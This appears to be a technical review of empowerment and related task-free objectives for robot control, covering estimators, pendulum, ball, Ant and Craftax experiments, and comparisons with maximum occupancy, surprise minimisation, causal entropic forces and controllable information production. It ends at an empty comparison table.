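With noise, even a small discrete problem requires a search for the best probing distribution. Klyubin and colleagues point to the *Blahut–Arimoto* algorithm, which information theorists developed in 1972. It works as follows:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence a, compute d(a) = Σ p(s | a) ln [p(s | a)/p(s)], which measures how far its outcomes differ from the average outcomes of all the sequences.
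3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by exp(d(a)), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the estimated capacity stops changing.

In the example with 100 actions, one round is enough. The 99 equivalent actions each have exp(d) = 1/0.99 and the unusual one has exp(d) = 1/0.01, so the unusual action gets half the probability and the others share the rest. Noisy problems usually take more rounds.

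The algorithm needs a finite list of action sequences, and the list grows quickly with their length. Five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and nearly 10 million over ten. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes a way to limit this growth by keeping only the sequences that contribute most and building longer ones from them.

### Continuous states and unknown dynamics

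Jung and colleagues extended the method to robots with continuous states and unknown dynamics. When states are continuous, the sum in step 2 becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution. They estimate it by *Monte Carlo* sampling, drawing random outcomes for each action sequence and averaging the logarithm over them.

Jung and colleagues learn the dynamics with *Gaussian processes*, a regression method that predicts a value and its uncertainty. The program fits a separate Gaussian process for each combination of action and state variable, so a pendulum with five torque settings and two state variables needs ten. The predicted uncertainty provides the noise that the capacity calculation requires. To look several steps ahead, the program uses its best prediction as the next state and ignores the uncertainty. Jung and colleagues accept the resulting error because they look only three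 or five steps ahead.

The actions still have to come from a finite list, and each round compares every sequence with every other. With five torque settings, that means about 16,000 comparisons for three-step sequences and 10 million for five-step sequences, multiplied by the number of random samples. In *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt called this unsuitable for a robot that has to compute empowerment as it moves.

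### Linearising the dynamics

In 2013, Salge, Glackin and Polani used the linear channel from the pendulum example to remove the need to list actions or sample randomly. Their program simulates what the robot would do without control, computes how a small change in each action would alter the final state, and applies water-filling to the resulting matrix. This method is fast and allows continuous actions, but it requires known dynamics and describes only what weak actions can do. Tiomkin and colleagues regard weak control as the interesting case, since a strong motor could force the pendulum into any state.

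The matrix also shows that empowerment for a pendulum needs to be computed over more than one step. In Karl and colleagues' pendulum model, a torque u adds 0.15u to the angular velocity and 0.0075u to the angle in a single step, wherever the rod is. If the noise is also the same everywhere, so is one-step empowerment, except near the speed limit. Gravity makes a difference only once it has had time to act on the displaced rod. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a three-step derivation in which one entry of the matrix, the effect of the first torque on the final velocity, depends on the state.

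### A lower bound that a network can learn

Karl and colleagues wanted to handle continuous actions without assuming that the actions are weak. Their method measures how well one can guess an action from the state it produces. The better the guess, the more the action must have influenced that state.

Let w(u) be the probing distribution, z′ the next state and p(u | z′) the true probability that action u led to z′. All of these also depend on the present state, which the formulas here leave out. Because mutual information is symmetric,

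I = the average of [ln p(u | z′) − ln w(u)]

The difficulty is p(u | z′), which requires an integral over all possible actions. Karl and colleagues replace it with a neural network's guess, q(u | z′). Adding and subtracting ln q gives

I = the average of [ln q(u | z′) − ln w(u)] + the average of [ln p(u | z′) − ln q(u | z′)]

The second average is a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. The first average is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and the second is the gap between that bound and the mutual information.

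When the robot that slips one time in ten lands on the left, the true probability that it chose left is 0.9. If q also gives 0.9, the bound equals the mutual information, 0.53 bits. If q is overconfident and gives 0.99, the bound falls to 0.32 bits. If q gives 0.5, the bound is zero, as though the robot had no influence.

In training, the program samples an action from w, predicts the next state with its model, and adjusts q and w together to raise the bound. Any increase comes from either a narrower gap or a better probing distribution. The model must be differentiable because the program passes gradients through it, and Karl and colleagues' learned models meet this requirement. Another network learns the policy the robot executes. After training, the robot only has to run this network, which is fast enough for real-time control.

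Mohamed and Rezende used the same bound in 2015 without a model of the dynamics. According to Karl and colleagues, optimising the probing distribution in that version amounts to making it as random as possible, so its randomness needs a separate limit. In their own version, more random actions are also harder for q to predict, which counteracts the push towards randomness.

A lower bound can still rank states wrongly. If q is accurate in one region and inaccurate in another, the first will score higher even when the true capacities are equal. The pendulum results give some reason to worry about this. Exact one-step empowerment is the same for a rod at rest upright and one hanging at rest, as shown above, yet Karl and colleagues' one-step scores, summed over a trajectory, peak at upright. Something other than the exact capacity must explain that peak, such as noise that varies between states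 or a bound that is tighter in some states than in others. Their five-step scores also peak at upright, as the linear calculation predicts.

### Learning a space in which the dynamics are linear

Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, returned to water-filling but removed its need for known dynamics. They train neural networks to translate observations and action sequences into new lists of numbers, chosen so that the effect of the actions becomes linear:

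new state = G(present state) × actions + noise

Another network computes the matrix G from the current state. G can vary between states in complicated ways, but in any one state the outcome depends linearly on the translated actions. The program then applies water-filling to G, without using a bound or sampling outcomes.

Training reduces the errors in reconstructing observations and actions from their translations, together with the error in predicting the translated future state. Penalizing the reconstruction errors stops the networks from making prediction easy by discarding information. The method uses camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. For the pendulum, it uses two successive images because a single one doesn't show how fast the rod is moving.

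The 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues combines this estimator with standard reinforcement learning programs and compares it with the variational estimators. Across ten training runs, its estimates varied less and settled sooner than theirs. On the pendulum, its scores and those from Karl and colleagues' method both resembled the analytical solution, but its scores were somewhat smoother.

Zhao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but this holds only if the learned channel matches the real one. Water-filling assumes the same amount of noise throughout the translated space, but the scale of that space depends on the networks, which may stretch some regions more than others. In the pendulum example, suppose a translation doubled all distances near the bottom and left those near the top unchanged. The half-second capacity of the hanging rod would rise from 0.63 to 1.21 nats, above the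 upright rod's 1.02, and a controller that maximized capacity would keep the rod hanging. The comparison with the analytical solution suggests that this didn't happen in their pendulum tests, but that check isn't available for a robot too complicated to have an analytical solution.

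## What do machines do when empowerment is their only objective?

Karl and colleagues tested their estimator on four simulated machines without giving any of them a task. The results are mainly plots and snapshots, with no success rates.

| Machine | Dynamics | Compared with | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Known | Nothing | Swings up and balances |
| One ball in a box | Learned | Random actions | Stays away from the walls |
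| Four balls in a box | Learned | Random actions | Stay away from the walls and rarely collide |
| Two-legged walker | Learned | Nothing | Keeps its balance |

### Getting a pendulum upright

Karl and colleagues mapped the pendulum's empowerment over all angles and velocities. The speed with the highest empowerment depends on the angle, and is low at the top but close to the maximum on the way up. They say this relationship would be particularly hard to model by hand. That is an exaggeration for the pendulum, because Tedrake's energy rule produces much the same pattern, but few machines have such a rule.

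They report that the trained policy reliably swings the rod up. To get this result, they had to tune the weight on empowerment relative to the term that keeps the policy close to a random one, raising it from 5 to 2,000 over 800 rounds of training.

Zhao and colleagues had less success with the same method. They trained controllers with three estimators (Karl and colleagues', Mohamed and Rezende's, and their own) and measured how far each machine stayed from the position where it should settle. All three worked for a ball in a box, but only Zhao and colleagues' estimator consistently balanced the pendulum. Karl and colleagues' estimator produced a map of empowerment close to the analytical solution, so a good map doesn't guarantee a good controller. The failure may also reflect the settings, since researchers rarely tune other people's methods as carefully as their own. With their own estimator,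 Zhao and colleagues also swung the pendulum up using only camera images.

Tiomkin and colleagues used known equations and a much weaker motor, limited to 1 newton-metre in either direction. With a horizon of half a second, their controller brought the rod upright in roughly 13 seconds, which is quick for such a weak motor. If the pendulum is a 1-kilogram mass on a 1-metre rod, the motor can hold it only about 6 degrees from the bottom, and bringing it to the top with well-timed pushes takes nine half-swings and about 11 seconds, even without friction. The same approach worked on a double pendulum, in which a second rod hangs from the end of the first, and on a cart-pole, in which the motor pushes a cart and the rod on top swings freely.

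### Why it swings without a reward for height

A half-swing takes about a second, so a controller with a half-second horizon can't predict the rod reaching the top. It doesn't need that prediction to swing the rod up, because speed also raises empowerment.

If the same 1-kilogram pendulum, without friction, passes the bottom at 6 radians per second, it coasts to about 126 degrees from the bottom in half a second. A brief push of unit strength at the start changes its final angle by about 0.46 radians, compared with 0.32 when the rod hangs still. Gravity counteracts a push most strongly at the bottom and less as the rod rises, and it amplifies the push once the rod is above the horizontal. A faster rod spends more of the half second higher up, so the push changes its final angle more.

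Near the bottom, the controller raises empowerment by pushing in the direction the rod is already moving. This adds energy, as Tedrake's rule does, although the objective contains no term for energy or height. Near the end of a swing, the same objective can make the controller briefly hold the rod up, which works against the swing back. For small swings, the energy gained near the bottom outweighs this loss, so each swing goes higher than the last. At the top, speed reduces empowerment because a moving rod soon leaves the region where gravity amplifies pushes, so the controller slows the rod.

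Karl and colleagues' policy can get through a backswing because it maximises the sum of empowerment over many steps. In their map of five-step empowerment, however, empowerment rises steadily along a path to the upright position, so a controller that only moves to states with higher empowerment could follow that path too.

### Balls, walls and a robot on two legs

In the single-ball experiment, the controls move the ball directly and a wall absorbs any movement into it. Random actions tend to leave the ball stuck at the walls, while Karl and colleagues' policy moves it towards the middle. Empowerment is the same wherever the ball can't reach a wall within the horizon, so the policy doesn't favour the exact centre over other such positions.

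The four balls are harder to control. Each has its own controller, which receives 44 numbers: the ball's position, its velocity and 40 laser measurements of the distance to whatever surrounds it. The controls are forces, so a ball keeps moving after a push. The learned policy kept the balls further from the walls and closer to one another than random actions did, yet they collided with each other less often.

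Walls and collisions reduce a ball's control over its own movement. Being near another ball raises its empowerment because each action then changes the laser readings more. The attraction therefore comes partly from the sensor, and balls that could sense only their own positions would gain less empowerment from approaching one another. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* reports that empowerment also leads to characteristic forms of group organisation in two other simulated systems, a pair of agents joined by a tendon and a flock whose members tend to align with their neighbours.

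For the two-legged walker, Karl and colleagues dropped the benchmark's reward and learned the dynamics from the robot's 24 measurements. The robot learned to balance. Their explanation is that a fallen robot can still move its legs, but the movement affects little else. They show the result as a series of snapshots, but they don't report how long the robot stayed up or claim that it learned to walk.

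Upright, central and unobstructed states recur because different actions lead to more widely separated outcomes there. In the published version of *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) prove a link between measures like empowerment and the sensitivity of the dynamics, which they describe with a generalised Lyapunov exponent. An upright pendulum is sensitive in this way, but a state needn't be unstable to have high empowerment. The middle of the box isn't unstable, and the ball has more influence there only because no wall blocks it.

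### Against hand-written rewards

Few of these experiments compare empowerment with the hand-written rewards it might replace. Zhao and colleagues did so on a cart-pole whose cart could move only within a limited region. They trained one controller on empowerment and two on different hand-written rewards. One reward was −θ², where θ is the rod's angle from upright, and the other was 1 when the rod was within 18 degrees of upright and 0 otherwise. They judged all three controllers by the average squared angle.

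Zhao and colleagues' training curves show that the controller trained on empowerment ended up about as close to upright as the other two and learned about as fast as the one trained on −θ². This is a good result because they judged the controllers by θ², which the −θ² controller was trained directly to minimize.

Balancing a rod suits empowerment, but the rewards were very easy to write by hand, so using empowerment saved little work. Empowerment also adds a learning problem, because the program has to learn to estimate it before learning to increase it. On the pendulum, the estimates took about 200,000 steps to settle, and the policy kept improving until about 1 million.

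### Larger worlds

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests empowerment in much larger simulated settings. Its method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), measures a state by the number of different *skills* the robot could carry out from there. A skill is a policy with an extra input z, a list of numbers that stays fixed while the skill runs. Unlike a fixed sequence of torques, a skill can react to what happens.

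Each training episode has two phases, and the program learns from both:

1. A seeking policy controls the robot for 100 steps and brings it to some state s₀.
2. The program picks a random z, and that skill takes over for 300 steps in the robot tasks or up to 900 in a survival game.
3. A classifier learns to guess z from s₀ and a later state s₊. The skill's reward is based on ln [q(z | s₀, s₊)/p(z)], where q is the classifier's estimate and p is how likely the program was to pick that z.
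4. The expected reward from s₀, averaged over random skills, is the estimate of its empowerment. The seeking policy receives this estimate as its own reward.

This is the lower bound described earlier, with skills in place of actions. If there were only eight equally likely skills and the classifier could always tell them apart, the state would score ln 8, or 2.08 nats.

Ji and colleagues compared SEE with Zhao and colleagues' method and Mohamed and Rezende's on three tasks. In each, they chose which variables counted towards empowerment:

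| Simulated task | What counts | SEE's seeking policy | SEE's skills | The two older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (a four-legged robot in an arena) | All 42 variables | Walks to the central region | Spread out across the arena | Barely move |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble it | Don't reach the ball consistently |
| BuilderBench (a gripper and three cubes) | The cubes' positions | Moves behind the cubes and stays there | Knock them in different directions | Disturb the cubes but don't stay near them |

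Ant and AntSoccer have the same robot and arena, so much of the difference in behaviour comes from the choice of variables.

Neither older method has complete public code, so Ji and colleagues had to rebuild both, and some of the failures may come from the rebuilt versions. To check these versions, they ran them on a pendulum and a ball in a box. Zhao and colleagues' method found the pendulum's upright state and the ball's central state, as it should, but Mohamed and Rezende's found neither.

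A robot can get a high score without having much influence. The classifier can learn to recognise skills from tiny differences in posture, so even a robot that hardly moves can score well. This happened with one variant of SEE in the Ant task. To prevent it, Ji and colleagues add random noise to the states the classifier receives, so that skills have to differ by more than the noise. The problem is close to reward hacking, with the estimate of empowerment as the proxy.

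### Wood, houses and zombies

The survival game is Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, which resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player has 17 actions, receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and condition, and can unlock 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. Ji and colleagues counted only control over the player's inventory toward empowerment. They left out health, hunger and thirst because control over health, for example, would include the ability to lower it.

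After a billion steps, SEE unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per game, averaged over five training runs. The best earlier method without a task reward unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. But SEE also used about 900 million simulated steps to train its classifier, which are not included in the billion.

The number of achievements an agent unlocks is also an imperfect sign of empowerment. When Ji and colleagues left a normalising term out of the skills' reward throughout training, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, but its scores were no longer a lower bound on empowerment.

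Earlier work had predicted that empowerment would lead agents to gather resources, change their surroundings and stay alive. All three behaviours appeared, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others:

- **Resources.** The agent collects wood and saplings, builds a crafting table and uses it to make tools. The achievement counts support this, and it is also the least surprising of the three, because only the inventory counted towards empowerment.
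- **Surroundings.** Early in training, the agent puts plants and crafting tables around itself when enemies appear at night, which Ji and colleagues call building a house. They show selected examples from all five training runs but don't say how often it happens.
- **Survival.** The agent dodges and kills zombies and skeletons. A dead agent controls nothing, so its empowerment is zero. Ji and colleagues report that an agent rewarded only for staying alive also learned to survive, but not the more complex crafting.

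The house-building has a forerunner in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, where simulated agents could take and place blocks in a world 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high. One kind of agent could climb, one couldn't and one could fly. All used the same controller, which looked 15 steps ahead, but they changed the world differently depending on how they could move. Crafter is a much harder test because its world is far larger and the agent sees only part of it.

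### Learning empowerment from recordings

SEE needs hundreds of millions of trial steps, which would be impractical on most real robots. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates empowerment from existing recordings.

The program creates 50 skills and predicts where each would lead, without running them. It builds these predictions from single recorded steps, using a recursion like the one for the value function. It then adjusts the skills to make their predicted futures easier to tell apart, while a penalty keeps their actions close to the recorded ones.

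Nobody can calculate the true empowerment in these environments, so Garg and colleagues judge their empowerment maps by whether they look sensible. In a maze, empowerment is highest at the two junctions and low in dead ends. In a soccer arena, it peaks around the ball. It drops sharply at the entrance to a teleporter that sends the robot to a random exit. When a gripper lifts a cube, empowerment falls because the gripper must stay closed to hold it. Garg and colleagues also adapted four older estimators to work from recordings, but none gave a comparable map. One gave nearly every position its maximum score, and the best of the four was noisy and captured only the coarser trends.

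The recordings limit what the method can find. In one soccer dataset, nearly every recording near the ball shows the robot dribbling it. Empowerment still peaks at the ball with a penalty weight of 0.001, but it drops there with a weight of 0.01, because every skill near the ball turns into dribbling and the program can no longer distinguish them.

Garg and colleagues used empowerment as a bonus to help robots explore while learning to reach assigned goals, not as the only objective. The bonus depends on the highest empowerment reached in a run, because a bonus for each state could discourage the robot from leaving states where empowerment is high. Compared with the same learning program without a bonus, it improved results in five of nine combinations of task and dataset and made little difference in the other four. They used five training runs for each combination and report success rates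 as plots. They also tried three bonus weights for each combination and reported the best, which gives the bonus some advantage over a program with no weight to choose.

### Physical robots

All of these experiments ran in simulation. Karl and colleagues left tests on physical machines to future work, and the two papers from 2026 don't include any either.

In their 2013 introduction to empowerment, Salge and colleagues wrote that there was very little experience of using it on real robots. The exception they gave was a Sony AIBO, a robot dog. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used empowerment to group the dog's situations into contexts, which they argued could correspond to concepts in the outside world. They didn't use it to control what the dog did.

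Researchers have applied related objectives to real robots. These also maximise mutual information between skills and states, but they are meant to produce a varied set of skills, whereas empowerment favours states from which many skills are possible. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a robot that learns skills without a reward. Once someone supplies a reward for a task, a planner chooses the sequence of skills. In *Constrained Skill Discovery* (2024), Atanassov, Yu and colleagues trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and the real robot could walk accurately to arbitrary points without further training. However, the training also used standard regularisation rewards, so the objective included some hand-written terms.

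The lack of hardware tests matters more for empowerment than for an ordinary cost function, because the upright pendulum's advantage depends on the noise being in the sensor rather than the motor. Researchers choose the kind and amount of noise in a simulation, but a real robot has both kinds, in amounts they would have to measure.

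## Which other objectives come from the dynamics, and how do they compare?

Empowerment measures how much a robot's actions can change what follows. Several other objectives also leave out the task but measure other things, such as how many different futures are possible, how varied the robot's own actions are, or how quickly small disturbances grow. Some bring a pendulum upright, as empowerment does, while others would leave it hanging or swinging at random.

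### Variety of future paths

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a force that pushes a system towards states with many possible futures. They consider every path that the system might follow over the next τ seconds while its surroundings disturb it at random, and they compute the entropy of those paths:

S(x) = −Σ p(path | x) ln p(path | x)

The force is F = T∇S, where S is the path entropy and T sets the strength of the force. It points in the direction in which S increases fastest. A path is the whole sequence of states, whereas empowerment usually uses only the last state.

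In simulation, a particle in a box moved to the centre. When the force acted on the cart of a cart-pole, the pole swung up from hanging and stayed upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that an upright pole can reach any other angle with little energy. A pole that kept spinning would also reach every angle, but always in the same direction, so its angular velocities would be less varied. In a harder test, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc stuck inside.

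These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong enough to lift the pole and the horizon was longer than the pole takes to swing through half a circle. For a 1-metre rod, this swing takes about a second, twice the horizon Tiomkin and colleagues needed with empowerment.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula should give no force in these examples. Suppose time passes in steps and each step adds a random kick. If the starting state is known, the path and the sequence of kicks can each be worked out from the other, so they are equally uncertain. A kick with variance ν has entropy ½ ln(2πeν), so a ten-step path has entropy 5 ln(2πeν) whether the rod starts at the top or the bottom. Gravity does spread the final angles more widely when the rod starts at the top, but this doesn't change the entropy of the whole path.

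Wissner-Gross and Freer had noted that the force vanishes if the dynamics are the same everywhere. Kappen's argument is much stronger, because it needs only the noise to be the same everywhere. It also covers the obvious ways out:

- Walls that absorbed the particle would make the entropy depend on position, but the examples have elastic walls, which only reflect the paths.
- If time is continuous, the entropy becomes infinite. Comparing the paths with those of some reference system would give a finite quantity and perhaps a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference system.
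- If part of the system is hidden, the argument fails. This might explain the puzzle with the discs, but not the box or the pole.

Wissner-Gross and Freer appear not to have published a reply. Their simulated pole did swing up, so something in the simulation must have produced a force, but if Kappen is right, it can't have been the entropy in the formula.

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) uses a version that gives every available future path the same probability, so the entropy is the logarithm of the number of paths. That number can differ between states even if the noise doesn't. On the grid described earlier, if a robot can't choose a blocked move, 25 two-step paths start in open space but only 11 start in a corner. Empowerment counts the cells where those paths end, which gives 13 in open space and 6 in a corner.

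### Variety in the robot's own actions

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent should keep its actions, and the states that follow them, as varied as possible for as long as possible. They call this the *maximum occupancy principle*. The value of a state is

V(s) = the expected sum of γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

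where γ is the discount factor. H(A | s) is the entropy of the action the agent takes in state s, and H(S′ | s, a) is the entropy of the next state once it has taken action a. The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts. A robot that maximises empowerment may behave almost deterministically, but under maximum occupancy the actions it carries out have to vary.

This objective adds up over time, so V satisfies a recursion like that of an ordinary value function. If α is 1, β is 0 and nothing is random except the choice of action, the recursion is

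V(s) = ln Σ exp(γV(next state))

with one term in the sum for each available action. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to its term.

A pendulum with five torque settings always has five actions available, so V is ln 5/(1 − γ) in every state and the best policy picks torques at random. The rod would swing about aimlessly instead of balancing at the top.

More interesting behaviour requires states that leave the agent only one action for ever, such as a fall or an empty battery. These states have a value of zero, so the policy tends to avoid them, but every available action keeps some probability. Suppose an agent always has two actions, one that changes nothing and one that kills it. The recursion becomes V = ln(exp(γV) + 1), and the chance of the fatal action is exp(−V), which falls as the value of being alive rises. With γ = 0.9, V is 1.80 and the agent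 takes the fatal action about one time in six. With γ = 0.99, V is 3.40 and it does so about one time in thirty.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle on a cart-pole that started near upright. A run ended if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The agent following the principle constantly swayed the pole through a wide range of angles, which the researchers describe as dancing. An agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it survived kept the pole nearly still, as did one that maximised three-step empowerment. The researchers count the swaying as a success because they want to explain why animals behave so variably, but an engineer who wanted a steady pole would prefer either of the other two agents.

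In a world of four rooms with food, the maximum occupancy agent visited every part unless each meal gave it very little energy. An empowerment agent kept alternating between the middle of a room and the food. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot was trained with soft actor-critic, a standard learning method that includes a bonus for varied actions. With the task reward set to zero, the robot learned to stay on its feet, walk around, and sometimes jump or spin.

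When β is above zero, the agent values random outcomes in themselves, which can cause problems. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to random neighbouring cells whatever it did. Agents with a larger β spent more time there, while those with a longer outlook spent less because they couldn't reliably get food from inside the room. In the cart-pole test, noise made the motor fail at random on half the track. A larger β also drew the cart to that half, which could shorten its survival time considerably.

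### Keeping surprises to a minimum

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, take nearly the opposite approach and reward a robot for staying in familiar states. As a run proceeds, the program fits a probability distribution p to the states the robot has visited so far. The reward for the next state is

r = ln p(state)

Suppose a rod's recorded angles have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. If p is a normal distribution, another angle of 0 gives a reward of 1.38, while an angle of 0.3 gives −3.12. A steadier history makes p narrower, which raises the reward for staying at the mean. The policy receives the current mean and spread as inputs, so it can learn to accept some surprise early to make later states more predictable.

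Rewarding a program for keeping its surroundings predictable works in environments that change on their own. In Tetris, where blocks keep arriving, the program learned to play almost perfectly because a nearly empty board is the easiest to keep predictable. Berseth and colleagues also placed a simulated humanoid on a pedestal while random forces and flying objects hit it, and it learned to stay on. In another task, the humanoid started out sliding towards a cliff and learned to brace itself against the ground. Two curiosity-based programs, which seek out unfamiliar states, learned to jump off the pedestal and the cliff.

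When little changes unless the robot acts, it can minimise surprise by doing nothing. A hanging pendulum with its motor off is perfectly predictable, so the objective gives no reason to swing it up. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a way to tell in advance which environments are suitable. They train one program to make the visited states as varied as possible and another to make them as predictable as possible, then compare both with random behaviour. In Tetris, seeking variety raised their entropy measure by only 1.5, while seeking predictability lowered it by 11.9. In the Atari game Berzerk the figures were 17.2 and 2.9, so minimising surprise would probably achieve little there.

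Maximum occupancy and surprise minimisation can both keep a legged robot from falling, the first because a fall ends the variety of its future actions, and the second because a fall is an unfamiliar event.

Surprise minimisation is only partly a dynamics-based objective. The reward for a given angle also depends on where the rod has already been, so it can be high in one run and low in the next.

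### One matrix for several objectives

Tiomkin and colleagues showed that several of these objectives are closely related. Their *generalised empowerment* is the largest mutual information between a sequence of actions and a later sequence of states, instead of just the final state. When the actions are weak, one matrix is enough to compute it. Each entry gives the effect of an action at one moment on the state at a later one.

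For the 1-kilogram mass on a 1-metre rod from the earlier calculation, with two brief pushes and two readings of the angle, the entries are:

| Reading | Push at 0 s | Push at 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|
| Upright, at 0.5 s | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Upright, at 0.75 s | 1.66 | 0.73 |
| Hanging, at 0.5 s | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Hanging, at 0.75 s | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Different parts of the matrix give different objectives:

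- Ordinary empowerment uses every push but only the last reading.
- A "kicked" version of the causal entropic force uses only the first push but every reading.
- The first push and the last reading, as the time between them grows without limit, give the system's Lyapunov exponents in the directions that the motor can push.

Every entry for the upright rod is larger than the corresponding entry for the hanging rod, so all three objectives favour the upright position. In simulations by Tiomkin and colleagues, ordinary empowerment took 13 seconds to bring the pendulum to the top, while the other two objectives took about 10.

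Unlike Wissner-Gross and Freer's original, the kicked version measures how strongly one chosen action affects the path and ignores the variety that comes from random disturbances. Kappen's objection therefore doesn't apply to it, since the action's effect depends on the state even when the noise doesn't. Because the two versions measure different things, the success of the kicked version doesn't show that the original formula works.

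### Instability as the objective

Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, do without mutual information and have the robot seek instability directly. They measure instability with *Lyapunov exponents*. If two copies of a system start almost identically and the gap between them is d(t), an exponent is the long-run average growth rate

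λ = (1/t) ln [d(t)/d(0)]

for very large t. A system has as many exponents as state variables, because gaps in different directions can grow at different rates.

The 1-kilogram pendulum has two. If two upright rods start a thousandth of a radian apart, the gap soon grows about 23-fold every second, so one exponent is 3.13 per second. The other is −3.13, which belongs to the special combination of lean and velocity with which a rod coasts up and comes to rest at the top. If the rods hang, the gap between them only oscillates, so both exponents are zero, and friction makes them negative. (The figures for the upright rod assume that it stays near the top.)

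Positive exponents also describe how fast a system produces information. Small errors in an upright rod's measured angle grow, so maintaining the same precision requires about 3.13 nats (4.5 bits) of new information from measurements each second. Mathematicians call this rate the *Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy*. By Pesin's theorem, it equals the sum of the positive exponents under certain conditions.

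The exponents depend on whether the motor reacts to errors. In *open-loop* control, the motor follows a fixed schedule of torques, so errors near the top grow exponentially at a rate of 3.13 per second. In *closed-loop* control, the torque responds to the measured state. If the torque is −20x − 6v, where x is the rod's angle from upright and v is its angular velocity, the equation of motion near the top changes from x″ = 9.81x to x″ = −10.19x − 6v, and errors shrink about 20-fold every second.

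Shah and Tiomkin define *controllable information production* (CIP) as the sum of the positive open-loop exponents along the path the robot is following:

CIP = Σ λᵢ, over all λᵢ > 0

For the pendulum, the open-loop sum is 3.13 nats per second at the top and zero at the bottom. Maximising the closed-loop sum would be a mistake, because a controller that balances the rod well removes the instability that the sum measures. With the open-loop sum, the robot can suppress errors and still score highly for being where they would grow without control. Shah and Tiomkin prove that, with the best possible feedback, the closed-loop sum never exceeds CIP.

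The term "controllable" is misleading because the sum depends on how errors in the state grow, not on whether the motor can correct them. If a robot could set a second, motorless double pendulum swinging chaotically, that chaos would add to its score even though the robot couldn't steer the pendulum. The controllers in the experiments had no way to raise their scores like this.

### Computing the sum

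To score a plan, the program simulates it and records a matrix Jₜ at each step. This *Jacobian* shows how a small change in each state variable would change the next state. The program then works backwards from the end of the plan, at step N, starting with the identity matrix I:

Y_N = I, and Yₜ = I + Jₜᵀ Yₜ₊₁ Jₜ

For a long plan, (1/2N) ln det Y₀ approaches the sum of the positive exponents per step.

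A system with one state variable shows why negative exponents add nothing to the estimate. If errors double at each step, J is 2, and Y goes from 1 to 5, 21, 85 and 341. After four steps the estimate is ln 341/8 = 0.73, and it approaches ln 2 = 0.69 as the plan gets longer. If errors halve at each step, J is ½, and Y never rises above 4/3, so its logarithm divided by twice the number of steps approaches zero.

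Y soon becomes too large for a computer to store. The program therefore keeps track of ln det Y and the inverse of Y, which stays small:

ln det Yₜ = ln det Yₜ₊₁ + ln det(Yₜ₊₁⁻¹ + JₜJₜᵀ)

In the doubling example, if Yₜ₊₁ is 5, this gives ln 5 + ln(0.2 + 4) = ln 21, which is the correct value. Shah and Tiomkin checked the method on chaotic systems whose entropy is known. For a system with 100 state variables, it gave an entropy of 25.70, compared with 25.69 from the standard calculation.

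The recursion comes from optimal control. The curvature of a value function measures how sharply the future cost rises as the state moves away from the planned path. When the cost is quadratic, the equation for this curvature has three parts: the curvature of the immediate cost, the growth of errors without control, and the reduction that control achieves. Removing the third part leaves the recursion for Y. Shah and Tiomkin also prove that the weights in the cost do not affect the long-run growth rate, so they can use the identity matrix. They take these results as a sign that CIP follows from control theory, whereas other objectives start from someone's idea of how an intelligent agent should behave. But the derivation shows only that the quantity appears in the equations, not that an agent should maximise it.

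The controller is a form of MPC. It samples hundreds or thousands of torque sequences, scores each by its estimated CIP minus a penalty on effort, and keeps the best. If time allows, it samples again around those. The best plans get the rod to the top and keep it there, because its open-loop growth rate is highest there, at 3.13 per second. The rate would be 2.6 per second if the motor held the rod 45 degrees from upright, and zero if the motor held the rod horizontal.

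For a ball in a box, the planner keeps the ball away from the walls, where a bounce would halve its speed and shrink any error along with it. This preference comes from the finite horizon. Errors in a free ball's position grow steadily as it moves, which raises the estimate for a plan of limited length. The preference would disappear as the horizon grew, because under the exact definition a free ball has no positive exponents and a bounce adds none.

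### Comparing heights

Shah and Tiomkin tested CIP on four simulated machines, all of which started by hanging straight down:

- a cart-pole
- a double pendulum with a motor only at the top pivot
- a triple pendulum with a motor at every joint
- a "gibbon", a flat humanoid with its feet fixed to anchor points.

The score is the average height of the tip, or of the gibbon's head, over the last tenth of the run. Hanging scores 0 and fully upright scores 1. The comparison includes empowerment and several methods that seek variety or novelty. One of these, APT, looks for plans that visit widely spread states. The last column gives the best result from four others, which learned by trial and error:

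| Machine | CIP | Empowerment | APT | Best of four learned methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
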